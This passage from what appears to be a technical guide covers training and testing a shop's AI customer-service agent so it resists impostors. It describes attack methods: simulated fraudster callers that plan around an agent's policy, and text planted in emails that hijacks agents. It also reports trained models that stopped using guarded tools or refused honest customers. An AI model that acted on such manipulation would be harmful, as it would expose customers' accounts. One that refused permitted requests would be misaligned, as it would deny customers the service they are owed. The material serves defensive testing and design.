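| 5% | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

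Training favours verifying first only when impostors make up between about 18% and 89% of callers. Below that range it pushes this model towards credulity, and above it, towards needless refusal. The share of impostors in ordinary customer conversations would be well below 18%. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that models start out with a similar bias towards credulity, because human raters prefer confident answers that complete the task.

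Deducting 1 for each unverified change removes the incentive to trust callers without checking. If *p* is the share of callers who are impostors, changing the address at once now earns −*p*, which is never better than zero. Verifying first earns 0.8 whatever the mix of callers. Refusing still earns *p*, so it earns the most once impostors exceed 80% of callers, a slightly lower threshold than before. Training therefore still needs enough honest callers, even with the penalty.

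The forgetful caller matters most just after a failed check, when she looks the same as an impostor. Training needs many examples of both. If every caller who fails in training is an impostor, the model may learn to end the conversation at the first mistake, and if they are all forgetful, it may learn to help callers guess. Since the tool enforces the limit on attempts, the model can offer every caller their remaining attempts.

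A training mix of impostors and real customers that works for verification can still make the model too suspicious elsewhere. Suppose 40% of people using somebody else's open session ask an odd question, such as what they ordered, and 2% of real customers do too. If half the callers in training are impostors, a caller who asks an odd question has a 95% chance of being one. If the real share of impostors is one in a thousand, the chance is about 2%. The verification tool returns the same result under either mix, but a model trained on the first would keep interrupting honest customers. The shop can correct for this by penalizing needless interruptions more heavily during training.

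### Should the gates be on during training?

None of the experiments here compares training with and without gates for identity checks, so what follows is mostly reasoning.

If the gates are on during training, the model practises with the system it will use, including the refusals. That seems valuable because the small models in *The Verifier Tax* rarely recovered from a refusal. Ray (2026) also points out in *What Can Be Enforced?* that once blocking changes what an agent proposes next, the agent's behaviour without the gate need not predict its behaviour with the gate.

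Training may not penalize the model for a mistake that the gate blocks. Suppose the model talks to the simulated impostor four times and, in two of those conversations, tries to change the address before any verification. The gate stops both attempts, so the database ends up correct in all four conversations and each gets a reward of 1.

A common training method compares each reward with its group's average. Here every difference is zero, so the model learns nothing from the four conversations. Li and Shi describe this problem in general for groups in which all attempts succeed or all fail. If each blocked attempt lowers the reward by 0.5, the rewards become 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The average is then 0.75, so training discourages the two premature attempts (−0.25 each) and encourages the other two conversations (+0.25 each).

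With the gates off, the final database does show the mistake. But the model may then learn to rely on its own judgement of who is calling. Simulated impostors could easily be recognisable, perhaps because they are pushier than the simulated Dana. A model that picks up on this can skip the tool and still score well, but the skill would be useless against a polite impostor, such as a flatmate.

The sensible middle course is for the shop to keep the gates on during training, log every blocked attempt, and penalize the model only for those caused by its own mistakes. If the model were also penalized when a forgetful caller gave a wrong answer, it would learn not to let her try again.

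The gate should also let the conversation continue after a refusal. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, tried two kinds of gate on seven models without training them. Blocking a bad call with a warning improved rule-following in five of the seven. Ending the run after three violations of the same rule was the worst setting for four of them, because it left no chance to recover. (Their milder gate let a call through if the agent simply repeated it, which would be no good for identity.)

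Yu's experiments come closest to testing the middle course. Yu, who also led the work on the NOMOS gate, let an agent act without a gate, then replayed its conversations through one and used the gate's refusals as training data. With the gate back on after training, it intervened in 8.8% of conversations, down from 39.2%.

A smaller trial on τ²-bench's airline tasks is consistent with the worry about hard gates. Yu added 102 of the model's own successful runs, recorded with a gate on, to its training data. Success rose from 23.3% to 40.0%. With the gate off, however, the share of database changes that broke a rule went from 40.9% to 46.8%, or from roughly 18 of 44 changes to 22 of 47. These counts are too small to show that compliance got worse, but they give no sign that it improved.

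### What training has achieved so far

Much of the relevant work trains models to follow an **instruction hierarchy**, which ranks the sources of their instructions. The shop's instructions outrank the customer's, which outrank any text a tool returns. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one.

In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini against a second model, which searched for messages that would make it break a higher-ranked rule, such as keeping a PIN secret. Code graded the replies. Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the model, with bounties for success. These attackers broke the original model in 36.2% of tasks and the trained one in 11.7%, although they made more attempts against the trained one. Adding another model to check the trained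 model's replies reduced its rate to 7.1%.

The mix of cases also mattered. Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that only looked forbidden, such as asking for a password that the instructions called "not confidential". Without these, robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for handling harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. *HIPO* (2026) and *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) both made half of their training requests conflict with the instructions and left the other half harmless. A shop could reasonably start with the same split, though neither paper's choice is much evidence about the best share of impostors.

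Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, made models much more resistant to conflicting instructions by training them on very artificial examples. In one, the operator asks the model to wrap the user's message in tags, while the user asks it to swap upper and lower case in the operator's message. Training on 9,544 such conflicts raised resistance by 34.3 points in Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points in Gemma4-12B-it. Both models are small, and nobody tested them against attacks adapted to the training.

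An instruction hierarchy helps when a caller tells the model to skip the identity check. It doesn't help much when an impostor says "I'm Dana", because that is a factual claim rather than an instruction, and the real Dana would say the same thing.

Yu's main experiment trained on tool calls instead. It used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant text in emails and documents to hijack an agent. For each task, Yu paired a successful conversation that broke no rules with one that was cut off just after a forbidden call, and trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the first. The share of conversations with a violation fell from 37.2% to 10.3%. It fell only to 31.9% when the rejected conversations were failures that broke no rules, so most of the improvement came from the gate's verdicts.

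Some of it was avoidance, though. Permitted money transfers fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 conversations, and success on the travel tasks that required a change dropped from 64.3% to zero. Yu concludes that a guarded action has to appear in both permitted and forbidden situations, or the model learns to avoid the tool altogether. Including permitted uses wasn't always enough, since those travel tasks needed the calendar tool and the training conversations contained 25 legitimate uses of it.

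The same kind of training failed worse on the τ²-bench airline tasks, where the model stopped changing the database at all. It still passed 31.7% of the attempts, against 21.7% for the untrained model, because the right answer to many of those tasks is to change nothing. A team that measured only success and violations would have concluded that the training worked very well.

Yu also recommends replaying ordinary conversations through the gate before training on its verdicts. In 26 of 71 successful conversations that the gate had marked as violations, it had refused something the user actually asked for. A faulty gate blocks honest customers in deployment, and training on its verdicts also teaches the model to turn them away.

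| Work | Main result | Does it test identity claims? |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Robustness 84.1% → 94.1% | No; its "impersonation" attacks fake a system message, not a customer |
| Chen and colleagues | Resistance up 34.3 and 19.4 points | No |
| Yu | Violating conversations 37.2% → 10.3% | No; the attacks are planted text |
| Li and Shi | Violations per task 3.71 → 0.66 on a command-line benchmark, with similar success | No; some exercises require a check before acting, but nobody lies about who they are |
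| Elkoussy and Perez | Rule-following up 17.5 points and accuracy up 38 on unfamiliar procedures | No; there are no callers |

Researchers also use reinforcement learning to improve customer service agents in general. *MUA-RL* (2025) includes simulated users in training and reports results on τ-bench and τ²-bench, and *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) also uses τ²-bench. Both rely on the benchmark's own measure of success, which is barely affected when an agent skips an identity lookup, so a higher score is little evidence of better authentication.

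There is decent evidence that training makes models follow rules more often, but almost none of it involves callers who lie about who they are. The Purdue study tested false identity claims on existing assistants, without training them.

### Could training replace the outside checks?

There is a serious case for relying more on training. Its gains carry over to situations the model hasn't seen. When Yu trained one model on only the banking and travel tasks, violations on the office tasks still fell from 34.8% to 16.7%. A trained model can also avoid mistakes that an outside check can't catch, such as made-up hints and promises in free text. Outside checks also fail in their own ways. A fixed check lets in anyone with the right stolen details, and one path bypassed Meta's email check.

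Error rates may also keep falling. If a trained model wrongly accepted one impostor in a million, an impostor would be as likely to get past it by luck as to guess a random six-digit code. Making Dana look for a code might then seem like a lot of trouble for very little protection.

Current models fall far short of that. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) found that a frontier agent with the policy in its instructions let forbidden calls run in 13 to 15% of attack conversations, while rejecting around 9% of harmless requests. The paper's specially trained guard cut successful attacks by 40 to 44%, which left more than half of them. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) put gates around GPT-5.2 on airline tasks, and the gates blocked something in 43 of 250 conversations.

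People attacking Guo and colleagues' trained model succeeded in about 0.4% of individual attempts. They weren't posing as customers, so this isn't a false acceptance rate, but at that rate an impostor who tried 10,000 accounts once each would get into about 40. Attackers can also improve with practice. An attacking model's success rate kept rising as the researchers trained it against a fixed copy of the defender.

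Even a much better model would have only the caller's words to judge by. In the earlier comparison with a fixed check, training can lower *e*, the chance of accepting an impostor who lacks the evidence, but not *k*, the share of impostors who have it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that spotted an attempted deception, one of them objecting that the sender was "offering authentication methods you control". The objection was sensible, but the agents had no independent way to check who was writing.

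A lower error rate also puts no limit on what each error can reach. Only binding the tools to the authenticated account does that.

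## Testing the finished agent

Before the shop lets customers use the agent, it should know whether a stranger can reach Dana's account and whether Dana gets what she asks for. If ordinary code controls access, a script can test whether a stranger can reach the account, without running the model. Only conversations can show how well the agent serves Dana, and they vary from one run to the next, so the shop has to sample them.

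### Test the access limit with a script

The script takes the model's place and sends tool calls straight to the software that runs them. It can't try every street name, but it doesn't need to, because access depends only on the tool, the route the call arrives by, the login state, and whose order or card the call names.

Suppose the shop has 12 account tools and four routes (chat, telephone, recovery, and handoff from another agent). The script tries five login states: none, expired, a telephone check, a password, and a fresh passkey. It also tries three order numbers: the test caller's own, one of Dana's, and one that doesn't exist. Testing every combination takes 12 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 720 calls, which a computer can send in minutes.

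All 240 calls that name Dana's order must fail. If even one succeeds, the shop has to fix the defect rather than decide whether the error rate is acceptable, because the same call will probably succeed whenever someone sends it.

Some faults appear only when calls come in a certain order, so the script should also:

- log out while an address change is waiting to run;
- approve a £60 refund, then change the amount;
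- use up the verification attempts, then start a new call;
- ask for the "latest order" from two accounts in turn, in case the software reuses a saved answer;
- combine the caller's own order with somebody else's saved card.

The script has to check what each call did as well as what it returned. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a shop whose password-reset tool takes a customer ID and an email address. The tool's code checks only that the customer exists, and the rule about using a verified address is in the text that the model reads. This suits a benchmark for models, but in a real shop it would be a fault, which a script could expose with one call. Sending the reset link doesn't change the shop's database, so the script should capture outgoing emails and texts as well as compare the database before and after the call.

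Testing the calls that should work also matters, because a broken tool that refuses every call would pass all 240 tests on Dana's order. The shop can test the script by removing an ownership check from a copy of the software and seeing whether any tests fail.

The script's main weakness is that somebody has to list the routes, and Meta's faulty recovery path shows how easily a list can miss one. It is safer to start from every function that can change an account or send a reset link, then trace everything that calls it. The script also doesn't test whether the evidence the shop asks callers for is good enough.

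### What a clean sample of conversations can prove

If the model decides who the caller is, the shop has to estimate how often the model lets in an impostor. If it fails in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If an agent fails in 1% of conversations, a test of 300 conversations will show no failures about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049. So a tester who sees no failures in 300 conversations can conclude, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%. After *n* conversations without a failure, the upper limit is about 3/*n*.

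| Conversations with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate | Impostors admitted in 10,000 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01 |

The last row matches one guess at a random six-digit code.

A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the shop would then need around 47,000 runs to support a rate of 0.01%. If the shop corrects the model's instructions after the failure, it can't keep the other 29,999 results, because they came from a different agent. A new model or prompt also means starting again.

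Cost isn't the main obstacle. If a simulated conversation costs 10p, 30,000 of them cost £3,000, which is not much for a bank. Three million would cost £300,000 every time the test is run.

Making the runs independent is harder. Each set of 153 attacks in *TACT-Bench* contains nine versions of each of 17 scenarios, with different names, orders and amounts. If an agent passed all 153, the formula would give an upper limit below 2% for its failure rate. But if the nine versions of a scenario nearly always succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 17 runs, and the limit is 16%.

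Even a test of 30,000 independent conversations measures the failure rate only for the kind of caller who took part. If one wording in 100,000 always fools the model, a test with 30,000 random wordings has a 74% chance of missing it. The shop's estimate of the failure rate then doesn't predict how often the model will fail against an impostor who finds that wording and reuses it.

Sampling is therefore a poor reason to trust verification by the model's own judgement. It works much better for ordinary service problems, because nobody is trying to find a conversation that makes the agent fail, and the shop needs only a rough estimate. If the agent needlessly transfers 10% of callers, the rate in a sample of 300 calls will usually be within about three percentage points of that.

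### Callers with a plan

In June 2025, Nakash and colleagues showed how misleading it can be to test an agent with a cooperative caller. They tested 50 τ-bench requests that an agent ought to refuse, each with two kinds of simulated caller. One simply asked for what it wanted. The other used CRAFT, a system of several language models that reads the agent's policy and plans how to get around it.

With GPT-4o playing the caller, the plain version succeeded in about half of its attempts against five airline agents, and CRAFT succeeded in roughly two-thirds. The agents ran on models of that time, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents.

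The 30 shop requests are more relevant here because the agent had to authenticate the caller before any sensitive action. The plain caller never got past DeepSeek-V3 in 120 attempts. If those attempts had been independent, they would have supported a failure rate below 2.5% for the agent. CRAFT succeeded in about one in six attempts with the same requests and agent. With four attempts at each request, it succeeded at least once on a third of the requests.

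That last figure is the counterpart of pass^k for an attacker, who needs only one success. Testers should therefore report results for repeated attempts as well as single ones. When Nakash and colleagues repeated the relevant rules to the agent before every reply, single attacks succeeded less often, but at least one of four attempts still succeeded in more than 80% of cases.

CRAFT could read the whole policy, an advantage that a real impostor may lack. But unlike a person, it didn't learn from one attempt to the next.

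No exact repeat with 2026 models seems to exist, but *TACT-Bench* comes close. Its callers can't see the policy, and they adapt their approach to the agent's replies. The table compares them with callers who had the same goal but no prescribed plan. In the last column, the caller first made an unrelated, honest request in the same conversation.

| Model | Failures, no set plan | Failures, adaptive plan | Failures, adaptive plan after an honest request |
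|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.8% | 28.2% | 42.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.2% | 36.0% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.3% | 33.6% | 51.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.0% | 42.5% | 66.0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22.9% | 48.4% | 63.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.8% | 47.1% | 63.9% |

These rates include more than break-ins. Hashemi Rad and colleagues also count a failure when the agent refuses the forbidden request but doesn't complete a permitted one the caller makes afterwards, and many of the attacks come from genuine customers who want a credit they haven't earned. Still, the pattern Nakash and colleagues found clearly appears in much stronger models too. The effect of the honest request is a good reason to test long conversations. Resending the policy to two of the models just before the attack didn't remove that effect.

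Pai and Xian (2026), in *FraudBench*, tried 107 attacks on bank agents that check two identity details out of four. Four agents withstood between 49% and 65% of the attacks. The results are preliminary. The study made one attempt per attack, included no honest callers for comparison, and ran several agents on small or cheap models. Each type of fraud had only nine basic tasks. The best agent withstood eight of nine account takeovers, which is consistent with a true rate from about 52% to nearly 100%.

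Their work also shows two ways a security test can make an agent look safer than it is. Some safety-trained models often refuse to play a fraudster, so the attack never happens. The shop should discard those runs instead of counting them as passes. A model that grades the transcript can also pass an agent for a firm refusal and miss that the agent gave out a phone number two messages earlier. The shop can catch this by putting a unique phone number and address in each test record, then searching the agent's replies for them with ordinary code.

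### How well do simulated callers stand in for people?

The same problem affects tests with honest callers. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) uses the term "benevolence bias" for the tendency of simulated callers to be too cooperative.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 451 people and 31 simulators played the customer in the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators tended to give a name, an email address and an order number all at once, whereas a person might say only that she needs help with a return. An agent that is bad at asking for missing details could therefore do well in simulation and then turn away many honest customers. When the researchers told one simulator to behave more like the people they had observed, some of its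 habits improved, but it resembled people less overall.

*Lost in Simulation*, published in January 2026, found that changing only the simulator could move GPT-4o's success rate on shop tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. The researchers then chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of success with a simulated caller, from 0% to 100%. The simulated average was therefore 50%, and the agent's success rate with people in the United States was 45.2%. Although these averages were within five points of each other, the simulated and human results at individual levels differed by 15 points on average.

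The researchers report that simulation underestimates the agent on the hardest tasks, where it succeeded 31% of the time with people. This is less surprising than it sounds, because they picked those tasks for their simulated success rate of zero, so the agent's rate with people could not be lower. The overestimate on moderate tasks, 60% in simulation against 39% with people, is more worrying.

The success rate was also higher for speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than for speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%), and the gap grew to 19 points among people over 55. The study didn't measure identity checks, but a shop should find out whether its agent rejects some groups of honest callers more than others. This takes a large sample, because an 11-point difference could easily be chance with 100 callers in each group but probably isn't with 300.

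*Risky-Bench* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Claude Opus 4.6 as the simulated caller barely changed attack success rates across seven agents and left their ranking the same. So the choice of simulator may matter less for comparing agents than for estimating how often one will fail. But two simulators can also agree because they are unrealistic in the same ways.

The shop should use simulators for thousands of cheap conversations and people for a smaller set of easy and hard ones. It should also pay some people to impersonate its test customers. If tests with simulators and tests with people favor different versions of the agent, the shop should rely on the tests with people.

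People can also misjudge success. They considered 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench had marked as failures to be successful, and about a third of those it had passed to be failures or only partly successful. A customer can't see the database, and checking the database alone can't establish that the agent was right to refuse her and explained why. The shop should record both judgements and read the conversations where they differ.

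### A scorecard

The figures below are invented. Agent A judges for itself who the caller is, and its tools run any well-formed request. Agents B and C have tools that work only on the authenticated account. The shop tested each agent with 300 simulated impostors and 1,000 honest callers, all of whom needed something from their accounts.

| Measure | Target | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
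| Cross-account access, by script | 0 of 240 | 240 of 240 | 0 of 240 | 0 of 240 |
| Disclosure before verification, to impostors | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| False rejection | At most 5% | 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Requests completed for honest callers | At least 75% | 83% | 52% | 79% |
| Needless transfers to staff | At most 10% | 5% | 24% | 8% |
| Median time per call | At most 5 minutes | 3 minutes | 8 minutes | 4 minutes |

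A is the best of the three in every conversation test, and the impostor conversations alone can't distinguish it from the others. But the script shows that only the model's judgement protects the accounts, so the shop shouldn't release A. A shop that tested only by talking to the agents would probably have chosen it.

B has no known security defect, but it completes only 52% of honest callers' requests. Of 1,000 honest callers, it rejects 180 and completes requests for 520 of the other 820, or 63%. C rejects 40 and completes requests for 790 of the other 960, or 82%. If B verified callers as well as C but handled requests as it does now, its overall completion rate would rise only from 52% to about 61%. Most of the problem therefore arises after verification, and asking for easier identity details wouldn't fix it. B's needless transfers alone would take staff 32 hours per 1,000 callers, at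 eight minutes each.

The agents in VAmoS Energy showed a similar split, with 99.0% for the access rule and 54.8% for exact account changes.

Hashemi Rad and colleagues combine security and service in one score. For each attack that an agent safely refuses, it scores the share of matching honest requests that it completes. It scores zero for any attack it doesn't refuse. The final score is the average over all attacks. An agent that refuses everybody therefore scores zero, and one that refuses every attack but completes only half of the honest requests scores 50%.

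This combined score can change which safeguard looks better. In *TACT-Bench*, a model that reviewed each proposed change cut failures under attack by an average of 9.4 percentage points, slightly more than the 8.4 points that fixed checks in code achieved. But the fixed checks raised the combined score by 8.6 points, while the reviewer raised it by only 2.0, partly because some agents handled honest requests worse with the reviewer in place.

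Pai and Xian prefer to score security and service separately, and they are probably right when the decision is whether to release an agent. A combined score would let good service offset a security flaw that gives access to Dana's account. The shop should reject any version that fails the script, then use the other measures to choose among the rest.
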